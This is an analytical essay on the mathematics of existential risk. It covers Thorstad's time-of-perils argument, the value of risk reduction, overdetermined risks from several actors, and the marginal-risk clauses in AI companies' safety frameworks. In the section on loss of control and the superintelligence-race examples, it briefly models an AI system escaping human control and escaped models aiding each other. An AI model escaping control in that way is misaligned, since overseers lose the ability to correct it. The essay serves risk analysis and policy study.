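| Value of the nth century from now | Gain if the risk is 20% (in present centuries) | Gain if the risk is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| n times as much | 0.5 | 50 |
| n² times as much | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| n³ times as much | 60.5 | 75 million |

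At 20%, humanity will probably die out before the growth amounts to much.

### What a year of life costs

Thorstad uses the model to correct an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who in 2017 considered a $250 billion programme that would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe. One of their figures for that risk is 2% per century. They assume that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, so extinction would cost 10¹⁶ years of life. The programme then costs

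$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶) = $0.125 per year of life

Now suppose that the total risk of extinction is 20% per century and that biological risk accounts for two of those 20 percentage points. Removing 1% of the biological risk forever lowers the total from 20% to 19.98%. The expected number of centuries rises by 1/0.1998 − 1/0.2, or about 0.005. Each century contains 10¹² years of life, so the programme gains about five billion years of life at $50 each, which is 400 times the original cost per year of life.

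If the programme lowers the risk in this century only, it gains 0.0002/0.2 = 0.001 centuries and costs $250 per year of life. Thorstad interprets the original estimate as a reduction in every century, but the estimate's formula includes only one century's catastrophes, so $250 is the closer comparison. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. The programme is more cost-effective than those charities if its effect is permanent, but not if it lasts only a century.

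If the total risk is lower, at 1% per century, and half of it is biological, the cost per year of life is $0.50 for a permanent reduction and $50 for one that lasts a century. The estimate of biological risk matters just as much. Another of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods puts that risk at no more than 8 in 100,000 per century. With a total risk of 20%, even a permanent reduction would then cost at least $12,500 per year of life. An analyst who corrected for background risk but chose the wrong biological estimate could still get the cost wrong by a factor of 250.

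### If the danger passes

These results depend on the assumption that the danger never ends. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought it might end. He imagined that civilisations on many planets invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and that some learn to limit how they use them and "safely pass through the time of perils". The time-of-perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

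Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century after that. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then adds

f[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − s)/s

centuries. The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than f. The rest is the gain afterwards: the risk removed now (fr), multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, multiplied by the expected length of the safe future. This table from *High risk, low reward* gives the centuries gained by removing a tenth of a 20% risk:

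| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the gain would be 0.1. If a short dangerous period is followed by very low risk, the gain is 1,600 times larger, but if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the gain is almost unchanged. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending a lot to survive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

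A short time of perils also removes much of the tension that Thorstad describes. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, with risk r in each, and we remove a tenth of this century's risk. The gain after the dangerous period is proportional to r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, which is greatest when r is 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, the reduction is therefore worth more the higher the risk is, up to 50% per century. If it lasts ten, that is true only up to 10%.

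### Reasons to expect a safer future

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power. Thorstad replies that they give few details of how this would happen or how far it would lower the risk. For example, Ord lists unity among the virtues that humanity could acquire. But China and India each contain over 15% of the world's people, so if their governments cared about everyone as much as they now care about their own citizens, they would have at most seven times as much reason to prevent extinction. Lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% would be a 2,000-fold reduction. Nobody knows how much the risk would fall if those governments cared seven times as much, so this comparison doesn't refute Ord, but it does show how large a reduction he is hoping for.

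Economists argue more precisely that, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) find that under the best policy, risk can rise with technological development and later fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution. Thorstad considers an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, one of the best arguments for the time of perils. He objects that the model makes consumption the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. He also doubts that societies will choose the best policy, since each country would rather let others pay for safety and most of the benefit goes to people in the distant future.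 The 2024 version starts from dangerous technologies, which partly answers his first objection but not his doubt about policy.

Space settlement is another common answer, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk. A settlement on Mars might not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligent machine, or from an engineered virus that a spacecraft could carry there. Settlements around distant stars would be much safer, since news of a disaster could arrive years before the danger did, but they are probably many millennia away, which would put us towards the right-hand side of the table.

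I find none of these as persuasive as a simpler argument, that some dangers happen only once.

A forum post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, uses Cotton-Barratt's distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does. The risk of nuclear war, for example, lasts as long as nuclear weapons exist. A transition risk comes from a single change, such as the first superintelligent AI, and much of the danger may be over if humanity survives the change. In Ord's estimates, AI accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points of risk this century. If most of that is transition risk, there is no reason to expect another 17% in each of the next two centuries.

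The post adds that a well-behaved superintelligence might suppress the other dangers too. Thorstad leaves that possibility out of his paper because it raises questions he couldn't settle in the space. This is a large gap, since many people who believe in a time of perils believe in it because of AI. But later technologies could bring transitions of their own, and Thorstad is right that past inventions give us little reason to expect those to be harmless.

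Sandberg (2017) shows in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* that a constant risk makes the chance of survival shrink exponentially, but that humanity could survive indefinitely if the risk fell fast enough. If the risk started at 20% per century and halved every century, humanity would have a 65% chance of never dying out. If it fell more slowly, to 20%/n in the nth century, extinction would be certain eventually, but the chance of lasting a million years would still be 14%, compared with about 1 in 10⁹⁶⁹ if the risk stayed at 20%.

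Risk also has to stay low in every century. One century with a 10% risk is about as dangerous as 100,000 centuries with a one-in-a-million risk each, so a few careless generations could outweigh the safety gained over many others.

### How likely safety has to be

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that a safe future can be unlikely and still account for most of the value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce extinction risk to almost nothing and, if it could, a 10% chance that people who escaped one catastrophe would avoid all the others until it did. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a hundredth of what it would be worth if it guaranteed a safe future. If a guaranteed safe future is enormously valuable, a hundredth of that value is usually still enormous.

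The next table applies several assumptions to Bostrom's cut of a millionth of a percentage point, made in this century only, with a constant population of one billion:

| What follows if humanity survives this century | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Certain survival for a billion years | 100 million |
| A 1% chance of that, and otherwise a 20% risk per century | 1 million |
| One more century at 20%, then 0.01% per century | 80,000 |
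| A 1% risk per century forever | 1,000 |
| 49 more centuries at 20%, then 0.01% per century | 52 |
| A 20% risk per century forever | 50 |

A 1% chance of lasting safety makes the reduction in risk 20,000 times as valuable as it is under a constant 20% risk. In the biosecurity example, the same chance lowers the cost of a one-century reduction from $250 to about $12 per year of life. The programme would match the $100 benchmark if preventing a catastrophe had a 1 in 1,300 chance of securing the full million years.

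Thorstad answered later the same month in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog. He objects to giving a surprising claim a "nontrivial" probability without substantial evidence for it. Nobody has measured the two 10% figures, and Bentham's Bulldog offers them only for the sake of argument. But Thorstad's own paper concludes that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive, and an inconclusive argument can easily leave a hypothesis with a probability above 1 in 1,300. To show that the biosecurity programme isn't worthwhile, he would need to show that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, which is much harder. (Bentham's Bulldog also relies on minute probabilities of 10⁵² or even infinitely many lives, which is a different and more controversial argument.)

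A better objection to the 1% calculation is that it assumes the action lowers this century's risk by the same amount in worlds that are heading for safety and worlds that aren't. If worlds that will become safe are already well governed, their risk this century might be a hundredth of the risk elsewhere. An action that removes the same fraction of the risk everywhere would then reduce risk a hundred times less in the worlds that matter most, and Bostrom's cut would save about 10,000 lives instead of a million. Another objection, from a reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post, is that the reply makes the case for reducing risk now depend on a technology that can end nearly all other risks, so people who don't believe in such a technology have less reason to accept the case.

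Uncertainty about the *size* of a constant risk has a more limited effect. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this figure is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% per year, the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should put the chance at 18%, but averaging the two annual rates first gives only 0.4%. Long futures are therefore much more likely than the average rate suggests. But if the risk is constant, eliminating it for this century adds one century to the expected length of the future under either figure, and so also when we are unsure which is right. Uncertainty makes a one-century reduction hugely valuable only if the risk might fall over time.

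### Changing risks and temporary effects

Real actions rarely reduce risk for exactly one century or forever. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán builds a model that works in years and lets the user choose how risk and value change over time. The model also includes persistence, which is how long an action keeps the risk down.

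In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and existential risk is 0.22% per year for the first century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% per year after that. An action halves the risk for five years, which raises humanity's chance of surviving those years by about 0.56%. The expected future is about 5,117 years long, so the action is worth 0.0056 × 5,117, or about 28.6 years. Multiplying these numbers works well here because the action is brief and the expected length of the future already accounts for later risks.

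Muñoz Morán then compares many combinations of assumptions. The following values are for an action that removes a hundredth of 1% of the risk for five years, measured in years of a world like today's:

| Risk over time | Each year equally valuable | Rapid growth up to a limit | Growth with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 180 | 0.34 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 8,600 | 55,000 |
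| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 7,000 | 44,000 |

When every year is equally valuable, the action is about 18 times as valuable under a time of perils as under constant risk. With cubic growth, it is about 160,000 times as valuable, because humanity is much more likely to survive until the best years. A second dangerous period reduces the value by only about a fifth. The time-of-perils hypothesis can therefore be somewhat wrong without changing the conclusion much, as long as the later dangers are few and brief.

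The argument for cubic growth is that settlers spreading in every direction would reach a volume of space that grows with the cube of time. Thorstad discusses such a model by Christian Tarsney, which compares spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on preventing extinction. If settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction is better as long as the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. If each colony instead needs a thousand years before it can send out its own settlers, the limit drops to about 0.15%. Neither speed is based on observation, so the largest numbers in the table are the least reliable.

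The value of a risk reduction also depends on how long it lasts. In the time-of-perils case with equally valuable years, extending the effect from 5 years to 50 makes it ten times as valuable, but extending it from 50 to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value, because most of the danger passes before the 500 years are up. Muñoz Morán guesses that effects rarely last more than 50 years. A new government may repeal a law, and if someone else would have passed the same law four years later, passing it earlier may reduce risk for only those four years. A shield against asteroids could last for thousands of years, but actions that reduce risk both greatly and for a long time are probably rare.

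These estimates also depend on how many people will live in the future. Thorstad cites projections by the demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who find that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives at stake, Bostrom's cut would save at most 300 of them, plus about 80 people alive today. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if a vast population had even a 1% chance of arising, the larger estimates would fall only a hundredfold, and Chappell doubts that current trends would continue after the invention of artificial wombs and robot nannies. Demographers have good evidence about the next few generations, but a projection of every future birth assumes that people will keep choosing small families for thousands of years. If that assumption is right, persuading people to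 have more children could increase the number of future people more than preventing extinction would.

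## Several actors creating the same risk

Stopping a dangerous project does not prevent a catastrophe that another project would have caused anyway. Such a catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. When several companies, laboratories or governments could each cause a catastrophe, each one's effect on the total risk depends on how dangerous the others are.

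### When any one actor is enough

Suppose there are n actors, actor i has a chance pᵢ of causing a catastrophe, and these chances are independent. The chances of escaping multiply, as they do for separate dangers, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

To find the effect of removing actor j, let S be the chance that none of the *others* causes the catastrophe. The risk is 1 − (1 − pⱼ)S with actor j and 1 − S without, so removing actor j lowers the risk by

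pⱼ × S

This is the chance that actor j would cause the catastrophe and nobody else would. With three equally dangerous actors, the results are:

| Risk from each actor | Total risk | Equal share of the total (points) | Effect of removing one (points) | Sum of the three separate effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 14.3% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 20% | 48.8% | 16.3 | 12.8 | 38.4 |
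| 50% | 87.5% | 29.2 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 33.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The proportional-share rule is nearly right when each actor's risk is 5%. It overstates the effect of removing one actor by a factor of more than 2 at 50%, and by a factor of 37 at 90%. The last column is the chance that exactly one of the three would cause the catastrophe. At 50% each, there is also a 50% chance that at least two would, in which case the catastrophe would still happen if one of them were removed.

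An actor can therefore seem less harmful just because its competitors have become more dangerous. With three equal actors, removing one reduces the risk most when each has a one-in-three chance of causing the catastrophe, and reduces it less as all three become more dangerous than that. But even a reduction of 0.9 percentage points means 72 million fewer expected deaths among 8 billion people.

Linear accounting is exact for one actor's own precautions, as long as the others don't react. The effect, pⱼ × S, is proportional to pⱼ, so an actor that halves its own risk achieves half as much as it would by stopping.

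Linear accounting fails when we add up the effects of several actors' decisions. Suppose three actors each independently have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 87.5%. Stopping any one of them lowers the total by 12.5 points, so addition predicts that stopping two would lower it by 25, but it actually falls by 37.5, to 50%. If each actor's chance is 90%, stopping all three removes 99.9 points of risk, 37 times the sum of the reductions from stopping each one alone. An agreement that binds everyone can therefore be very valuable even if no participant would achieve much by stopping alone.

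### When the harm needs two contributions

Some harms happen only if several actors contribute. Suppose terrorists can make a deadly virus only if a laboratory publishes the recipe and a DNA supplier fails to check its orders. If each of these failures has an independent 50% chance of happening, the risk is 25%. Preventing either one removes all 25 percentage points, so the separate effects add up to 50 points, twice the total risk. With n necessary contributions, the separate effects add up to n times the total, as they did for Parfit's four rescuers.

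AI models can combine in a similar way, because one may be good at a task where another is weak. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with either of two models and a 10% chance with both. The first model released adds one percentage point and the second adds nine. The company that releases the second model can't use the first as an excuse, because the first model's availability makes releasing the second more dangerous.

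### When the risks are correlated

Developers' methods may share a hidden flaw if they are similar. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the usual way of training AI is unsafe. If it is unsafe, each of three developers has an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it is safe, none of them can cause one. Each developer's overall risk is 5%, as in the second row of the table, but the total chance of a catastrophe is 8.75%, compared with 14.3% if the developers' risks were independent. Removing one developer lowers the total by 1.25 percentage points instead of 4.5.

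Fixing the flaw would remove all 8.75 points if every developer adopted the fix. A developer who found and shared such a fix would therefore reduce the risk seven times as much as one who stopped. This makes safety research more valuable compared with quitting, but only if the researchers succeed and their competitors use the result.

### Dividing the total

Since the actors' separate effects rarely add up to the total risk, they can't be used to divide it. An alternative is to use Shapley values, which always add up to the total. An actor's Shapley value is the risk it adds when the actors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

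Suppose that A has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe and B has an independent 50% chance, so that the total is 90%:

| | A (points) | B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Added if A arrives first | 80 | 10 |
| Added if B arrives first | 40 | 50 |
| Shapley value (the average) | 60 | 30 |
| Effect of removing this actor | 40 | 10 |

A government deciding how much to pay to close B should count the benefit as 10 points, because A's risk will remain. Using B's Shapley value would make the closure look three times as effective as it is. When all the actors are identical, each one's Shapley value is an equal share of the total, so using it to decide what to do repeats the mistake in the share-of-the-total view that Parfit criticized.

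Shapley values also depend on who we count as an actor. Suppose A and B both need chips from the same supplier. If we include the supplier, its Shapley value is 51.7 points, A's falls to 26.7, and B's falls to 11.7. The total risk is unchanged, and closing B still lowers it by 10 points.

Shapley values make more sense as a way to divide blame or compensation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause it. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable, and a court that divided the compensation by Shapley values would charge each company a fifth.

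### Marginal risk in AI companies' policies

AI companies sometimes make an argument like the mine owners'. Many have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and the precautions they will take. In these documents, marginal risk means the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

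Williams and colleagues reviewed the frameworks for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six of these explicitly or implicitly compared the company's models with those of competitors:

| Company and date of framework | How other models affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
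| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust its security if public models with weaker security have similar abilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | It asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what its model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
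| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what its model adds to public research and existing tools |

These clauses are fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed weaker restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't mention competitors' models in this way.

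Of the six, only Anthropic and OpenAI give much justification. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic argues that if another developer is already creating a serious danger, lowering Anthropic's safeguards would add little risk. OpenAI argues that the other developer's model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve.

A competitor's carelessness can make your own precautions less effective at reducing the total risk. Suppose a criminal group needs to steal only one of two equally dangerous models, and that the two thefts are independent. If the group has a 90% chance of stealing the competitor's model, a lapse that raises its chance of stealing yours from 10% to 50% increases the chance that it gets at least one from 91% to 95%. If the group had only a 10% chance of stealing the competitor's model, the same lapse would increase the total from 19% to 55%, which is nine times as large an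 increase.

Companies may also worry about falling behind, because safeguards can be slow and expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Williams and colleagues point out that none of the frameworks gives this worry as a reason.

### When the total really stays the same

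Before lowering its safeguards on these grounds, a company would need to know that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that copying them wouldn't raise the total risk much. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without being sure the model needed them, and it presumably knew far more about its own model than about anyone else's. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always detect them by using the model. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to conclude, despite these doubts, that lowering its safeguards is justified.

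Even with perfect information, the argument works better for some dangers than for others. For deliberate misuse, it needs at least three things to be true:

- Attackers know about the competitor's model.
- They can easily switch to it.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

Suppose a hundred groups want help with a biological weapon. Sixty know about an obscure model that will help them, and the other forty know only a famous one that refuses. If the famous model's developer removes its safeguards because the obscure one has none, the number of groups that can get help rises from sixty to a hundred.

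For accidents, the argument usually fails, because the total harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose bad medical advice from a poorly protected chatbot seriously injures ten people a year for every million users, and two companies each have 100 million users, with no overlap. If only one company has weak safeguards, its chatbot injures 1,000 people a year. If the second company copies the first, its chatbot injures another 1,000 people, so the harm isn't overdetermined.

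Loss of control over an AI system could be more like an accident than misuse. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and adding a second roughly doubles the risk, to 1.99% if the two are independent. The total could be higher if escaped models help each other, or lower if both would escape in the same circumstances. The companies' argument is therefore strongest for misuse by a well-informed attacker who needs only one model, and much weaker for the loss of control that many people fear most.

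### How small increases add up

A new model's marginal risk can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack would be 1% without AI, is 5% with the models now available, and would be 5.2% after one more release. The new model's marginal risk is 4.2 percentage points relative to a world without AI and 0.2 points relative to the present. Both figures are correct, but the first is the effect of all AI, including the new model, and the second is the effect of this release alone.

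If every company measures the risk it adds against the current level, that baseline rises with each release. Suppose ten companies each release one model a year, each release adds 0.1 points of risk, and every company promises never to add more than 0.5 points in a single release. After five years the total has risen by five points, although no company has broken its promise. A company that wanted to add a whole point could also stay within the limit by splitting its release into ten smaller ones.

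Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" and suggested that companies might benefit from shared practices, though it is still unclear what those should be.

A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulation. Williams and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen for baselines set at an earlier date, such as the models available in 2023. With a limit of 0.5 points above that baseline, the ten companies would have to stop after the fifth release. But this limit would block the sixth company because of danger the first five had created, even though its model adds no more than each of theirs. Someone would therefore still have to decide which companies may release models before the limit is reached.

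The decline could also be sudden, because one careless company can lower everyone's standards at once, as in the race between AI teams. OpenAI's 2025 framework tries to prevent this by requiring OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than the careless company's. If every other company followed that rule, their safeguards would all be stronger than the careless company's, but possibly only slightly.

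### What the policies require in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and the company's policy page (2026) still listed it as current in December. Anthropic says it used to promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable absolute level, whatever other developers did. It now separates the precautions it plans to take regardless of competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

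The new policy still allows marginal analysis. But if Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited. If marginal analysis plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the board's members, must both approve the report.

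Anthropic makes its firmest promises where its own behaviour would matter most. If it has a clear lead in developing highly capable AI, it promises to delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead, unless it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors that have such AI or soon will can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. In both cases nobody else is likely to cause the catastrophe, so S is close to 1 and Anthropic's own risk counts almost fully. Anthropic makes no similar promise if several competitors are careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing even then.

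*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post published on the day of the rewrite, expected some readers to be upset about the move away from hard commitments. It pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about these constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The worry is reasonable, because a company could easily lower its standards by copying the permission to use marginal analysis without the reporting and approval rules.

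OpenAI's April 2025 wording sets stricter conditions for lowering safeguards. The company must rigorously confirm that another developer has released or developed a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company was still applying it in September, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. "Critical" is one of the two levels of danger that the competitor clause covers.

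Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September 2025, but still argues in the new version that some precautions have much less social value unless the whole industry takes them. For example, protecting one company's model from theft does much less good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another. This dependence on others also gives each company a reason to wait, so the precautions that most need everyone's participation are the most likely to be delayed.

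### Is marginal risk just an excuse?

People rarely accept this kind of argument about other dangerous work. Imagine a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second laboratory is equally careless, that hardly makes the first one acceptable. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. A European principle for transport goes in the opposite direction and requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. (Biosecurity is a partial exception, since adding one more laboratory may seem less worrying if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated.)

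Yet a correct marginal analysis wouldn't excuse the careless laboratory either. If the two laboratories' risks are independent, closing one lowers the monthly risk by 0.99 percentage points, almost the full 1%. Over a year, it lowers the risk from 21.4% to 11.4%. The second laboratory is an excuse only if it is almost certain to cause a pandemic anyway, or if the two would fail in the same circumstances. A company that calls its marginal risk negligible must therefore believe that its own risk is tiny, or that others already put the world in grave danger.

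For advanced AI, some people do believe the second. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. The first one built settles humanity's fate, because a safe one would stop any dangerous ones from following. Each developer is equally likely to be first, and each has only a 10% chance of making its AI safe. The total risk is then the chance that someone succeeds, multiplied by 90%:

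| Developers | Chance that someone succeeds | Total risk | Added by the last developer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 |

With three developers, an equal share of the risk would be 29.8 points, about ten times what the third developer adds. So even when there are only a few leading AI companies, one of them may add only a small part of the total. But the third developer still adds 230 million expected deaths among people now alive. This calculation assumes that the other two developers continue whatever the third does. If all three agreed to stop, they would remove the full 89 points.

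Such an agreement might be easier to keep than it sounds. A developer that broke it and succeeded would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, including its own staff, so even a selfish developer should prefer to keep the agreement if it trusts the others to keep it. The developers would then face a problem of mutual trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But a developer that wrongly believed its own AI was safe could still be tempted to break the agreement.

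### When joining a race lowers the risk

A careful developer may make the world safer by replacing a careless one. This is a better defence of marginal analysis than the claim that one more careless developer hardly matters.

In the last example, suppose the third developer has a 50% chance of making its AI safe instead of 10%. Each of the three has a 33.1% chance of being first, so the total risk is

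0.331 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5) = 76%

This is ten percentage points lower than the 86.4% risk from the first two developers alone. The third developer lowers the total risk as long as its own chance of failure, if it gets there first, is below 81%. An absolute limit on risk would forbid it to take part, which would increase the expected number of deaths.

Anthropic's policy similarly argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters a great deal. The risk of misuse depends on their safeguards,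 and the risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong.

A more basic reason to use marginal risk applies even to a company with no special talent for safety. As in Parfit's rescues, a choice should be judged by the difference it makes. Money spent on a safeguard that changes nothing could have paid for one that works. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is often the right measure and that it is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely they are. They object to using competitors as the baseline.

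This defence is right about what a decision-maker should calculate, but the answer depends heavily on whether developers replace or add to one another. In the example with a 50% safe developer, only the first superintelligence matters, so a careful developer reduces the risk by winning in place of a careless one. If each developer's AI could instead cause a separate disaster with probability pᵢ, the total risk would be 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). An additional developer, however careful, could then lower the total only indirectly, for example by sharing safety research or persuading governments to regulate.

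The calculation must also include the effect on everyone else's behaviour. Anthropic defines marginal analysis as comparing its own risks with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a competitor's risk is partly avoidable if that competitor speeds up in response to Anthropic's models. A new developer can make rivals hurry, attract investment to the field, or make an agreement harder to reach. If the third developer had turned a likely agreement between the first two into a race, it would have raised the risk by up to 76 points instead of lowering it by ten.

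Every company also has a reason to believe that it is the careful one. In an October 2026 open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio complains that each American company thinks it must win because only it would use the technology morally. They can't all be right, and a developer that overestimated its own chance of making AI safe would get the wrong answer even if it applied the formula correctly.

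Joseph Carlsmith, whose six-step model Bates used, accepts much of the defence but thinks the overall situation is unacceptable. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argues that the benefits of superintelligence don't justify the present risk of building it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. He wants governments and companies to prevent *anyone* from building it until they understand how to do so safely, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone.

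Carlsmith considers the reply that each company should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. If the companies reasoned in the same way, one company's decision to stop would be evidence that the others would stop too. He answers that some competitors appear determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so a decision by Anthropic to stop wouldn't be evidence that they would. In the earlier example of three actors who each create a 50% risk, stopping lowers the total risk by 12.5 percentage points if nobody follows and by 87.5 if everyone does. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out anyway and turn to advocacy or public safety research.

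### The individual employee

Carlsmith wrote his post in November 2025, when he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He sees a double-digit percent chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and says everyone who works there should face the possibility that Anthropic itself will be responsible.

Carlsmith thinks that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever effect the employer already has, so someone who joins a company that makes the world worse should expect to make it worse too. But one person's work can push in a different direction from the company as a whole, and he thinks this can outweigh the general effect. He says people have to judge this case by case, allowing for bias, and he gives no number for his own effect or anyone else's.

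Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, partly because he feels worse about an AI industry without it. He is trying to estimate a removal effect, but he notes that if Anthropic didn't exist, its staff would be doing something else. One argument against the company is that it has already attracted too much AI safety talent, some of which might have been more useful elsewhere. Carlsmith admits that he adds to this concentration by joining. He also doesn't think the decision to join depends entirely on whether Anthropic is good for the world, because he knows safety researchers at companies he considers more harmful whose work there still seems right to him.

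Bengio is less hopeful about what such people can achieve from inside. He grants that employees of the leading companies have far more information and resources than the public, which is a reason to stay. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. He asks each researcher to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards disaster.

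Bengio's letter quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, on the mood there. According to Coxon, people at the company had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. People who reason this way take everyone else's behaviour as given. Bengio replies that each person has a choice, and that organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, are short of time and of people like them.

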